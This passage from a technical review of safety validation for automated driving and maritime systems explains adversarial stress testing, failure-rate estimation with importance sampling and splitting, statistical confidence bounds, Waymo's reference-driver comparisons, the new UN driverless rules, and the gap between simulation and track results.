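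The evidence on speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as the tree search. They get this figure by multiplying the steps in an average tree search run by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for a reliable result, and even then it holds for only two of the three scenarios. The table gives the steps for a single run, in which the tree search needed 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep reinforcement learning in those two scenarios, but far fewer in the third.

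The scores aren't true log-probabilities either. The study replaced log p(x | s) with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance of a disturbance from the average, measured roughly in standard deviations. For a bell curve, the log-probability falls with M²/2, which penalises large disturbances much more heavily. Under the study's formula, five disturbances of one standard deviation get a total penalty of 3.5, while a single disturbance of ten standard deviations gets 2.4. Under the bell curve, the penalties are 2.5 and 50. The study's reward can therefore favour one very large disturbance over several small ones that are far more likely together.

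The second scenario shows how useful a likely failure can be. The pedestrian walked into the road at a normal pace, and the car hit them because it had ignored them until they left the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest that the car should watch for pedestrians beyond the edge of the road. They blame the pedestrian in the other two scenarios, so those collisions gave them no reason to change the car. They propose counting only collisions the car is responsible for, which would require formal rules like those of responsibility-sensitive safety.

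### Ships and language models

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a ship's collision avoidance system, using a simulator that reveals only part of its state. The adversary, a neural network, steers two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints. Its memory of earlier observations should help it infer the hidden part of the simulator's state.

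After training on 100 traffic situations, the adversary caused a collision in 68 of them. The average over five training runs was 66.8%, compared with 65.2% for the same algorithm without a memory. The version without a memory did better in three of the five runs, so it is uncertain whether the memory helps. Each training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores.

An adversary that has learned to defeat one system may not work on another. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the ship's evasive turn from right to left, the collision rate fell from 68% to 19%. Training the adversary further on both versions raised it to 55%. A team that uses an old adversary to test an updated system could mistake a drop in collisions for an improvement in safety.

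*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive stress testing to language models that plan actions from written descriptions of a situation. One of the paper's two kinds of disturbance rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Engineers can measure how often a sensor makes an error of a given size, but the probability of a particular wording is harder to estimate.

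### How the model and the reward shape the answer

Which failure is most likely depends on the assumed probabilities. Suppose the pedestrian in the three-step example is near a school, where the probability of running at each step is 0.10 instead of 0.01, and the probability of nothing unusual is 0.70. The running path now has a probability of 0.049 and the sensor path 0.028, so the running path becomes the more likely of the two. Dependence between errors also changes the probabilities. If one missed detection raises the chance of a second from 0.20 to 0.60, the sensor path in the original example becomes three times as likely.

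Similar assumptions affected the ACAS X results. The simulation left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots more careful, so Lee and colleagues believe that sudden aggressive manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts. Because the simulated sensors had no noise, the search could not find failures caused by noise. Testers can repeat a search under several plausible models to see whether the most likely failure stays the same.

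Even with a perfect model, the most likely failing path may account for little of the total risk. If one failing path has a probability of 0.001 and 500 others with a different cause have a probability of 0.0001 each, the others add up to 0.05, but the search returns the first one. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) both object that such searches tend to converge on a single failure.

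An alternative is to generate many failures in proportion to their probability. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this with a neural network that produces sequences of sensor errors. It measures what share of the runs end in a collision, how closely these match the common types of failure, and how much of the full variety they cover. An adversary that repeated the most likely failure could score well on collisions but would score badly on variety.

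The parts of the reward that guide the search can also favour one kind of failure. Koren and colleagues' penalty is smaller when the pedestrian ends up near the car, so early in training the adversary learns to move pedestrians towards it. This may be one reason why two of their three scenarios ended with a pedestrian walking into the car's path. Sitorus and colleagues reward the other ships for steering towards a point where they would meet the ship under test. Another term penalises sharp changes of course, but a smooth course towards a collision can still be one that hardly any real crew would take. The steering bonus has no counterpart in Lee and colleagues' formula, and with it the highest-scoring path is not necessarily the most probable. Testers who need such a bonus to find failures can recalculate each path's probability without it before deciding which failure to fix first.

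## Estimating how often the system fails, and what a clean result shows

An adversarial search can show whether a system can fail, but not how often it fails in normal use. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and sensor errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with errors drawn at random from an assumed error model, the truck never collided. When an adversary trained by adaptive stress testing chose the errors, the truck collided in 94.6% of 300 runs.

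Both results describe the same software. The second shows that collisions are possible, but its percentage reflects how well the adversary had learned to cause them. People deciding whether to release a system also need an estimate of how likely it is to fail, which Corso and colleagues describe as important for acceptance and certification.

### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw n scenarios independently from a probability model of normal use, run them, and divide the number of failures by n. If the true rate is p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). When p is small, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so it depends on np, the expected number of failures.

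Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If the rate is 10⁻ʳ, that means 10ʳ⁺² runs (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026), so a rate of one in a million takes 100 million runs. To collect reference data for *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a computer cluster ran plain sampling for three weeks. In one of four intersection scenarios, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 collisions.

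### What a clean result supports

If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.0003 per run. The truck's 2,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.0015, or one collision in 667 runs. If the truck's true collision rate were one in 1,000 runs, it would still have had a 14% chance of completing all 2,000 without a collision.

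The same reasoning works when some runs fail. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. The upper bound is the highest failure rate at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. With one failure in n runs, the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

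On real roads, American drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles, according to figures cited in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). To support the claim that it crashes no more often, a car would have to drive 3/0.0000019, or about 1.6 million, miles without a crash. Serious crashes are much rarer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that clearly demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Strictly speaking, the count restarts with every software change.

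The 3/n bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the scenarios come from normal use. A search breaks both assumptions because it uses earlier scores to choose scenarios. Suppose a car fails in 1% of normal runs, always at dusk, and a search spends 10,000 runs on midday fog because early scores there were low. If the search finds no failure, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03%, about 33 times lower than the true failure rate.

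The bound is also invalid if engineers fix the failures found in a random campaign and then rerun the same scenarios. The second run may be clean because they adapted the system to those scenarios, so they need to draw new ones.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw scenarios from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, and give each failure a weight equal to its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test:

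estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · fail(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if scenario x ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 1% of normal drives take place in fog, and the car fails in 2% of foggy drives and never in clear weather. Its true failure rate is 0.0002. The testers run 1,000 simulations, half of them in fog, and see ten failures. Each foggy run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0002. Without the weights, it would be 0.01, 50 times too high. Plain sampling would need 50,000 runs to produce ten failures.

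The method becomes unreliable if q rarely produces failures that account for much of the failure rate in normal use. Suppose the car also fails in one of 10,000 clear-weather drives, which raises the true rate to about 0.0003. The 500 clear runs will contain no failure in 95% of campaigns, so the typical estimate is still 0.0002, a third too low. If a clear-weather failure does occur, its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0022. The estimates are correct on average, but almost none are close to the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It can make an estimate badly wrong even though testers see many more failures than before.

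One precaution is to use a defensive mixture, which draws part of the sample from normal use. If a share α of the runs comes from the dangerous distribution and the rest from normal use, no weight can exceed 1/(1−α), which is 2 when α = 0.5.

The formula behind the 3/n bound doesn't work for weighted results. Dietrich and colleagues derived a replacement:

p ≤ Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N−1))

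Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and 1−β is the confidence level. With W = 2 and 95% confidence, a campaign with no failures gives a bound of about 17/N. Under this formula, a clean campaign with importance sampling therefore supports a weaker claim than an equally long one with plain sampling.

The advantage appears when failures do occur. In one experiment, a car had to brake behind another, starting from speeds and distances that a simplified model classified as safe. The simulated car couldn't brake as hard as the model assumed, so some of these starts led to collisions. As Dietrich and colleagues increased the number of runs, N, the gap between their bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling. At those rates, 100 times as many runs would make the gap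 about 100 times smaller, rather than 10 times.

### Learning the sampling distribution

The ideal distribution for importance sampling would produce only failures, in proportion to their probability in normal use. Every failure would then have a weight equal to the failure rate, so the estimate would be exact. Nobody can construct this distribution without knowing the failure rate, but the cross-entropy method described earlier can approximate it, starting from the distribution for normal use. To estimate a rate, the method has to weight the selected scenarios by p(x)/q(x) before it fits the next distribution, so that scenarios that are likely in normal use have more influence. Once real failures make up more than the share selected in each round, for example 1%, the method keeps all of them. Testers then draw a new batch from the final distribution and calculate the weighted estimate.

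O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to a complete driving system among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of California motorway. They trained neural networks on recorded traffic to imitate human drivers and varied the networks to get different driving styles. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Under the learned distribution, the other cars boxed in the car under test, and the cars behind it were 20% faster.

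The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that relied mainly on laser sensors.

| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Threshold 0.14 s | Threshold 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.3 million | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |

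The cross-entropy method helped with the rarer event but not with the more common one. Across all experiments, it produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up over road testing of 10P to 300P times, where P is the number of processors, but much of this comes from simulations running faster than real time on many machines.

The table also leaves out the 100 batches of 5,000 runs used to learn the distribution. If all 600,000 runs had gone into plain sampling, the standard error at the lower threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy method. For a second car that drove by camera, 20 batches of 1,000 runs were enough to learn the distribution, and the settings from the first car worked without further tuning.

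The cross-entropy method can also fail completely if the chosen type of distribution doesn't fit the failures. In the intersection scenario with 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs, it used a single bell-shaped distribution and found no collisions. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) instead combines several flexible distributions, because a distribution that fits one part of the failure region may miss other parts.

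### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that come closest to a failure. In a review of the method, Tuffin and his co-authors describe splitting and importance sampling as the two main techniques for simulating rare events.

For example, testers might set levels at gaps of 10 m, 4 m and 0 m between two cars. They start 1,000 normal runs, and in 100 of them the gap falls below 10 m. They copy each of these ten times from the moment it crossed that level and continue with new random events. Of the 1,000 continuations, 50 reach 4 m. They copy each of these 20 times, and 20 of the 1,000 new continuations end in a collision. The estimated failure rate is

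(100/1,000) × (50/1,000) × (20/1,000) = 0.0001

Plain sampling would find 0.3 collisions on average in 3,000 runs. But the 20 collisions aren't independent, because several may come from the same original run.

The simulator must be able to restart from the middle of a run, and the score must change gradually before a failure. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 5 m ahead, nothing earlier in the run shows that the run is worth copying. Testers can also apply the idea to scenario parameters that stay fixed throughout a run, by making small random changes to the most dangerous scenarios at each level.

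### Traffic that is only occasionally hostile

Importance sampling is difficult for long drives because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. If many vehicles behave unusually at many moments, the run weights vary enormously. Feng and colleagues let the surrounding cars drive normally almost all the time and trained a neural network to choose the few moments when one of them should do something dangerous.

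Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such traffic because almost all the data came from moments when no crash was possible. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes these moments and joins the critical ones together. When the researchers first trained traffic only to cause as many crashes as possible, the dense method removed 99.3% of the time steps and the network learned, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

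They then trained the traffic to help estimate the crash rate, using a reward based on the variance of the estimate. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
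| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that the researchers added to its view. Nobody ran the normal-traffic tests on the tracks, so the figures for normal traffic are the number of tests the researchers would have needed. The reduction in tests ranges from a factor of about 2,000 in simulation to more than 100,000 on the tracks. These factors exclude training, but the traffic trained for the motorway also worked for a second driving program without retraining.

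In the motorway simulation, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs with trained traffic, compared with 0.000016% in normal traffic. The raw crash rate was about 20,000 times the true rate, and the weights corrected for this. A variant of the training raised the raw crash rate further but underestimated the true rate, so more crashes don't necessarily mean a better estimate. Feng and colleagues modelled vehicles and road shapes but not weather, so their results don't cover crashes in rain.

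### Sampling the whole range of failures

Engineers who want to fix a system need varied and realistic failures as well as a failure rate. The diffusion model for intersections from the previous section learns to produce such failures from its own simulations. In each round, it generates sensor errors and then trains on the 10% of runs that came closest to a collision. In the scenario where the cross-entropy method found no collisions, 21% of the model's runs ended in collisions, and these covered about 80% of the variety in the 1,028 reference collisions. When the other car came from the left, the model covered only 43% of the variety, and the cross-entropy method covered 24%.

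Warner and colleagues tried a similar diffusion method on the commercial truck. Only nine of its 300 test runs ended in a collision, far fewer than with adaptive stress testing, but the sensor errors in those nine were much more likely to occur. In five of the nine, the truck could have avoided the crash by braking within its limits, so the researchers attribute those five collisions to the planner.

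These collisions don't contradict the 2,000 clean runs, which allow for a failure rate of up to 0.15%. The 3% isn't an estimate of that rate, because the diffusion method doesn't sample from normal use. To estimate the rate from its output, testers would have to calculate how likely the model was to generate each failure and apply the weights.

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, presents falsification, failure probability estimation, formal methods and runtime monitoring in a common framework, and includes implementations of the algorithms.

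### Coverage and when to stop

A coverage measure shows how much of the described scenario space the tests have reached. Pairwise coverage, a common choice, requires every pair of values from different attributes to appear together in at least one test. With ten attributes of ten values each, this takes at least 100 tests, while covering every combination would take 10 billion. A pairwise test set is certain to reveal a failure that happens whenever the car turns left in rain, but it may miss one that also requires darkness.

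For continuous parameters, testers can measure how evenly the scenarios fill the space. This gives a guarantee only if they know a limit on how fast the outcome can change as the parameters change. Suppose that changing the starting gap by 1 m never changes the smallest gap in the run by more than 0.5 m. If a run is safe by a margin of 2 m, every starting gap less than 4 m from the one tested is also safe, if nothing else changes. Testers rarely have such a limit for systems with neural networks, because a small change in the scene can make the network miss an object.

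A third approach is to divide scenarios into groups and test each group. Parashar and Fan ran one scenario for each of their 20 groups of crash reports. This covers the types of crash in the records, but a car that passes 19 of the 20 doesn't necessarily have a 5% failure rate, because some groups are much more common than others. Intersections account for 91% of the reports and traffic circles for less than 1%. To calculate an overall rate, testers would have to estimate the failure rate within each group, multiply it by the group's share of normal driving, and add the results. O'Kelly and colleagues doubt any claim of coverage for driving, because the number of possible combinations is so large.

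The target failure rate determines when testers can stop. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need 30,000 clean runs. If they see one failure, the formula for a single failure gives a new total of 47,400 runs. But deciding to extend the test after seeing the failure gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so testers should plan such extensions in advance and use stricter limits.

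A search has no such stopping rule. Testers often stop when it no longer finds new kinds of failure, but there may be others that the method cannot find, as happened with random testing in the SafePlanner experiment.

If the runs are random, testers can estimate the probability that the next run reveals a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. I. J. Good published this rule in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If four kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, the probability is about 0.0004.

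### Comparing a car with an attentive driver

The standard ISO 34502 describes two kinds of safety target for automated driving. One is a limit on how often dangerous behaviour may occur, such as once in a given number of hours. The other is a reference driver, whose performance the system must match in each situation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo combines them. Waymo's scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving, and expert knowledge. In each, another road user does something unexpected, and the car has to brake or swerve.

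The reference is a computer model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard. The model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and the best of the three results counts. No human driver performs this well all the time. Waymo compares its car with the model within groups of similar scenarios, so that good results in one group can't hide poor results in another. It doesn't require the car to beat the model in every scenario.

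*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) tested the Waymo car and the model driver on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of them, the Waymo car had to make an emergency manoeuvre. It prevented 12 of these collisions (75%) and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented 10 (62.5%) and reduced the risk by 84%. The car also had a lower injury risk than the model driver in all 16 cases, which is stronger evidence than a difference of two collisions. The model driver started each emergency at the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the emergency manoeuvre, not the driving before it.

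Waymo (2022) reports that the car's performance was consistently comparable to or better than the model driver's across the full set of scenarios. Waymo was testing its own product. The tests don't provide a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road. Kusano and colleagues say explicitly that the tests aren't meant to provide one.

### Safety cases and the new United Nations rules

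Companies use these results in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Scenario tests support the claim that the car can handle known hazards, and failure rates support claims about the overall risk. Waymo combines its scenario tests with other evidence, including hazard analysis and simulated deployments, and covers problems such as broken sensors separately.

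On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers must present a safety case and show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles under the UN Regulation. According to the same database, the Global Technical Regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

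As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. It will be legally adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but regards them as a starting point rather than final proof that the technology is safe.

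The 3/n bound requires independent runs from normal use, which monitoring after release can provide. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers 1.6 million miles in 16 days. The bound then applies to the software version the fleet ran and the roads it drove on.

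## Whether failures in simulation occur in the real world

If a car crashes in simulation but would have stopped on a real road, engineers may spend weeks on a fault that doesn't exist. The opposite error, where the car stops in simulation but would have crashed on the road, may lead them to release an unsafe car. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these errors false alarms and false confidence. Their survey, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, covers 235 studies of the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. The most direct way to measure this gap is to repeat simulated scenarios with a real car.

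### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with the right turn described earlier, in which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They used laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs to build a virtual copy of part of GoMentum, a test site in California. Their Scenic program varied only the pedestrian's delay, first walk and pause. The safety specification required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so a violation at the front of the car is a collision or nearly one.

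The researchers chose seven cases to test on the track from a plot of the 1,294 simulated runs, about 2% of which were unsafe. Two were failures (F1 and F2), three were safe but had failures nearby in the plot (M1 to M3), and two had only safe scenarios around them (S1 and S2). They left out a group of failures with long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

The car was a Lincoln saloon running Apollo 3.5, which dates from January 2019, so the results don't describe current self-driving software. A motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road, and a person started the motor by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, repeating all 1,294 simulations would take 26 full days of driving.

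The table gives the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian in each run.

| Case | Result in simulation | Simulated distance (m) | Distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | unsafe | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | safe, near failures | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | safe, near failures | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
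| M3 | safe, near failures | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of predicted failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of predicted safe cases, 14 were safe. The exception was a run of M3, where the car stayed 5.85 m away in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. The car's distance also varied widely between runs of the same case, from 3.40 to 14.38 m for M2.

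If all the runs were independent, these results would put the rate of unsafe runs at at least 29% for the predicted failures and at most 28% for the predicted safe cases, each with 95% confidence. But several runs of one case test the same prediction, so counting seven results instead of 23 is more cautious. The two predicted failures had the highest shares of unsafe runs, which would happen by chance one time in 21 if the simulation had no predictive value. The simulation therefore probably helped the researchers pick dangerous tests. The study can't show what share of real failures the simulation misses, because the researchers chose the safe cases by hand from one part of the scenario space.

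### Where the differences come from

Fremont and colleagues measured the parameters that the equipment had actually produced in four track runs, then simulated each run five times with those parameters to see how much of the gap remained when the scenario matched exactly. The simulated car followed a similar path but turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model the slight uphill slope properly. Apollo also would not start from the real car's position, so the researchers had to move the simulated car slightly.

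Rendering and sensor models don't exactly reproduce real sensor data, so a network receives different inputs in simulation than in the real world. For example, a simulated laser scanner may return fewer points than the real one. Small details of an image can also change a network's output, and it is hard to predict which details matter.

Vehicle dynamics affect how a car responds to a command. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent the same steering commands to a small radio-controlled car and to its simulated copy. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. The simulated car's was 0.98 m in both directions, which is close to the real value for right turns but much too small for left turns. The researchers suspect that the simulator's developers had calibrated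 it on right turns.

A real car carries a different computer from the one that runs the simulation, so its detections may arrive at different times. At 20 m/s, a detection that arrives a tenth of a second later leaves the car 2 m less to brake in, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

The behaviour of other road users is probably the hardest part to reproduce. The pedestrian at GoMentum was a machine with three settings, and a person's reaction time still affected when it started. Real pedestrians respond to the car, for instance by stepping back when it creeps forward. In the 2026 survey, 84 studies dealt only with perception and 15 only with the behaviour of traffic.

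### Transferring a guarantee from simulation to reality

*Conformance* means that the traces of a real system always stay within a known distance of the simulated ones. If engineers could establish this, they could prove statements about the real system by examining the simulation.

The distance has to take account of both position and time. Fremont and colleagues used the *Skorokhod metric*, which for two traces x and y is

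d(x, y) = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest ‖x(t) − y(r(t))‖ )

The function r matches each moment of one trace to a moment of the other, in the same order. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest result that any such matching gives, with one second of time shift counting the same as one metre of separation. If two cars drive the same route at 5 m/s but one starts a second late, they are 5 m apart at any moment, but their Skorokhod distance is only 1.

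Suppose the trace records the gap between the car and the pedestrian, and every real trace lies within a distance ε of a simulated one. At matched moments, the two gaps differ by at most ε metres. If the gap always stays above 2.5 + ε metres in simulation, it stays above 2.5 metres in reality. Deadlines also need a margin. The real car is guaranteed to stop within 4 seconds only if the simulated car stops within 4 − ε seconds.

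The average distances between the track runs and their simulated copies were 5.05, 5.08, 5.85 and 10.88. These figures are for the car's path, but if the gap to the pedestrian can differ as much, certifying a case as safe requires a simulated gap of more than 7.5 m, even with the smallest figure. None of the seven simulated cases reached 6 m, so the method could not certify any of them, including the four that were safe in every track run. Four measurements also can't establish an upper limit for all future runs.

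Averaged over the whole route, the paths were much closer. A second measure, which also allows for differences in timing, gave values between 0.9 and 1.4. This explains how the simulation could be useful for choosing tests but too inaccurate for guarantees, since a collision depends on the worst moment, which an average can hide.

### When the same simulation gives different results

The five simulations of each track run also differed from each other, by Skorokhod distances of 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

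Many simulators add variation of their own. Some of it is deliberate, such as random gaps in a laser scan, and testers can make it repeatable by fixing the random seed. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the causes of unintended variation include physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time. If two calculations run in parallel, either may finish first, even with a fixed seed.

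*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured how much the paths of cars and pedestrians in CARLA varied between repeated runs. The paths deviated by up to 59 cm from the average path. The variation stayed within the tolerance the researchers had set only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the simulation ended at the first collision.

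Such small differences can grow until they change the verdict. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran the same driving program repeatedly on each of the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark in CARLA. On 43.6% of the routes, the program passed in some runs and failed in others. The rule against hitting other vehicles was among the rules most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent verdicts, but a different program drove the car, so the simulator may not account for the whole difference.

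The rate of inconsistent verdicts between runs of the same test depends heavily on the set-up. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found them in 1% to 74% of tests across five combinations of simulator, driving program and scenario. The lowest rate came from a set-up that tested only lane keeping. In one CARLA scenario, the car drove normally in one run, but in another it left the road, crossed a car park and hit a building.

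Variation between runs of the same scenario affects a search in two ways. First, random variation may look like improvement. If the score varies by half a metre between runs, a change that lowers it by 0.2 m may have had no effect, yet simulated annealing will accept it. Second, the search may discard a scenario that fails only sometimes. If a scenario fails in 20% of runs, the chance of seeing a failure is 20% with one run and 89% with ten. When Amini and colleagues ran each random test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. They conclude that comparisons between search methods may be unreliable if they count failures from single runs.

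The worst of several runs is useful for finding failures, but testers need the share of runs that failed to estimate how often failures happen. Removing inconsistent tests is also risky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that gave varying results. This makes a dataset cleaner, but it may remove scenarios near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which are the most likely to vary and are also what a falsification search is meant to find.

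Repeating tests takes a lot of time, and a few repeats miss many inconsistent tests. If a scenario fails in 10% of runs, two runs give different verdicts only 18% of the time. Amini and colleagues therefore trained programs to recognise inconsistent tests from a single run. The programs' F1 scores were 0.85, 0.82 and 0.96 in three set-ups, clearly higher than those of a method that ran each test at least twice. Testers could use such a program to decide which scenarios to repeat.

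Fremont and colleagues suggest that scenarios with consistent results are more likely to be reproducible on a track, while large variation may mean that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes. If the software causes the variation, the real car's results will probably vary too.

### Several simulators and SimFusion

Another remedy is to run a scenario in two simulators and trust the result if they agree. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that a result that appears in both is less likely to be an accident of one simulator. This works for errors the simulators don't share. If both leave out the glare of a low sun, both may wrongly show that the car is safe at sunset. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly say in their survey that the reported benefits of combining simulators don't establish agreement with physical tests.

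Using two simulators can also save time if one is faster. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combined a detailed simulator with a faster one for each of two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator produced laser scans and modelled the car's physics. The faster one gave the driving software the true positions of all objects and moved the car according to simple geometry.

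SimFusion used a program trained on 592 scenarios, each run in both kinds of simulator, to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the verdicts would agree. During the search, a genetic algorithm proposed new scenarios. If the predicted chance of agreement was above 80%, SimFusion used the simulator that needed less computation, and otherwise the detailed one. The program differs from a surrogate model, which has to predict the score itself.

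The table shows the average number of failures per search. Every method ran for the same amount of time on a given scenario, and the researchers confirmed all failures in the detailed simulator.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
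| Lane change on a motorway (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and used 31% fewer detailed simulations. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours, which is worthwhile only if a team reuses the predictor for several searches.

Most of the gain seems to come from having a fast simulator for part of the search, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to the predictor. Compared with choosing between the simulators at random, SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. Random choice must therefore have found over 80% as many failures as SimFusion, well above the number from the detailed simulator alone.

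The rates of agreement are also less reassuring than they look, because when the simulators agreed, it was almost always that the car passed in both. They agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the motorway scenarios failed in the more detailed one, and SimFusion had missed these failures.

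None of these tests involved a real car. They measure how well a simulator that takes little compute can stand in for a detailed one, but they don't measure the detailed simulator's own errors.

### Putting real equipment in the loop

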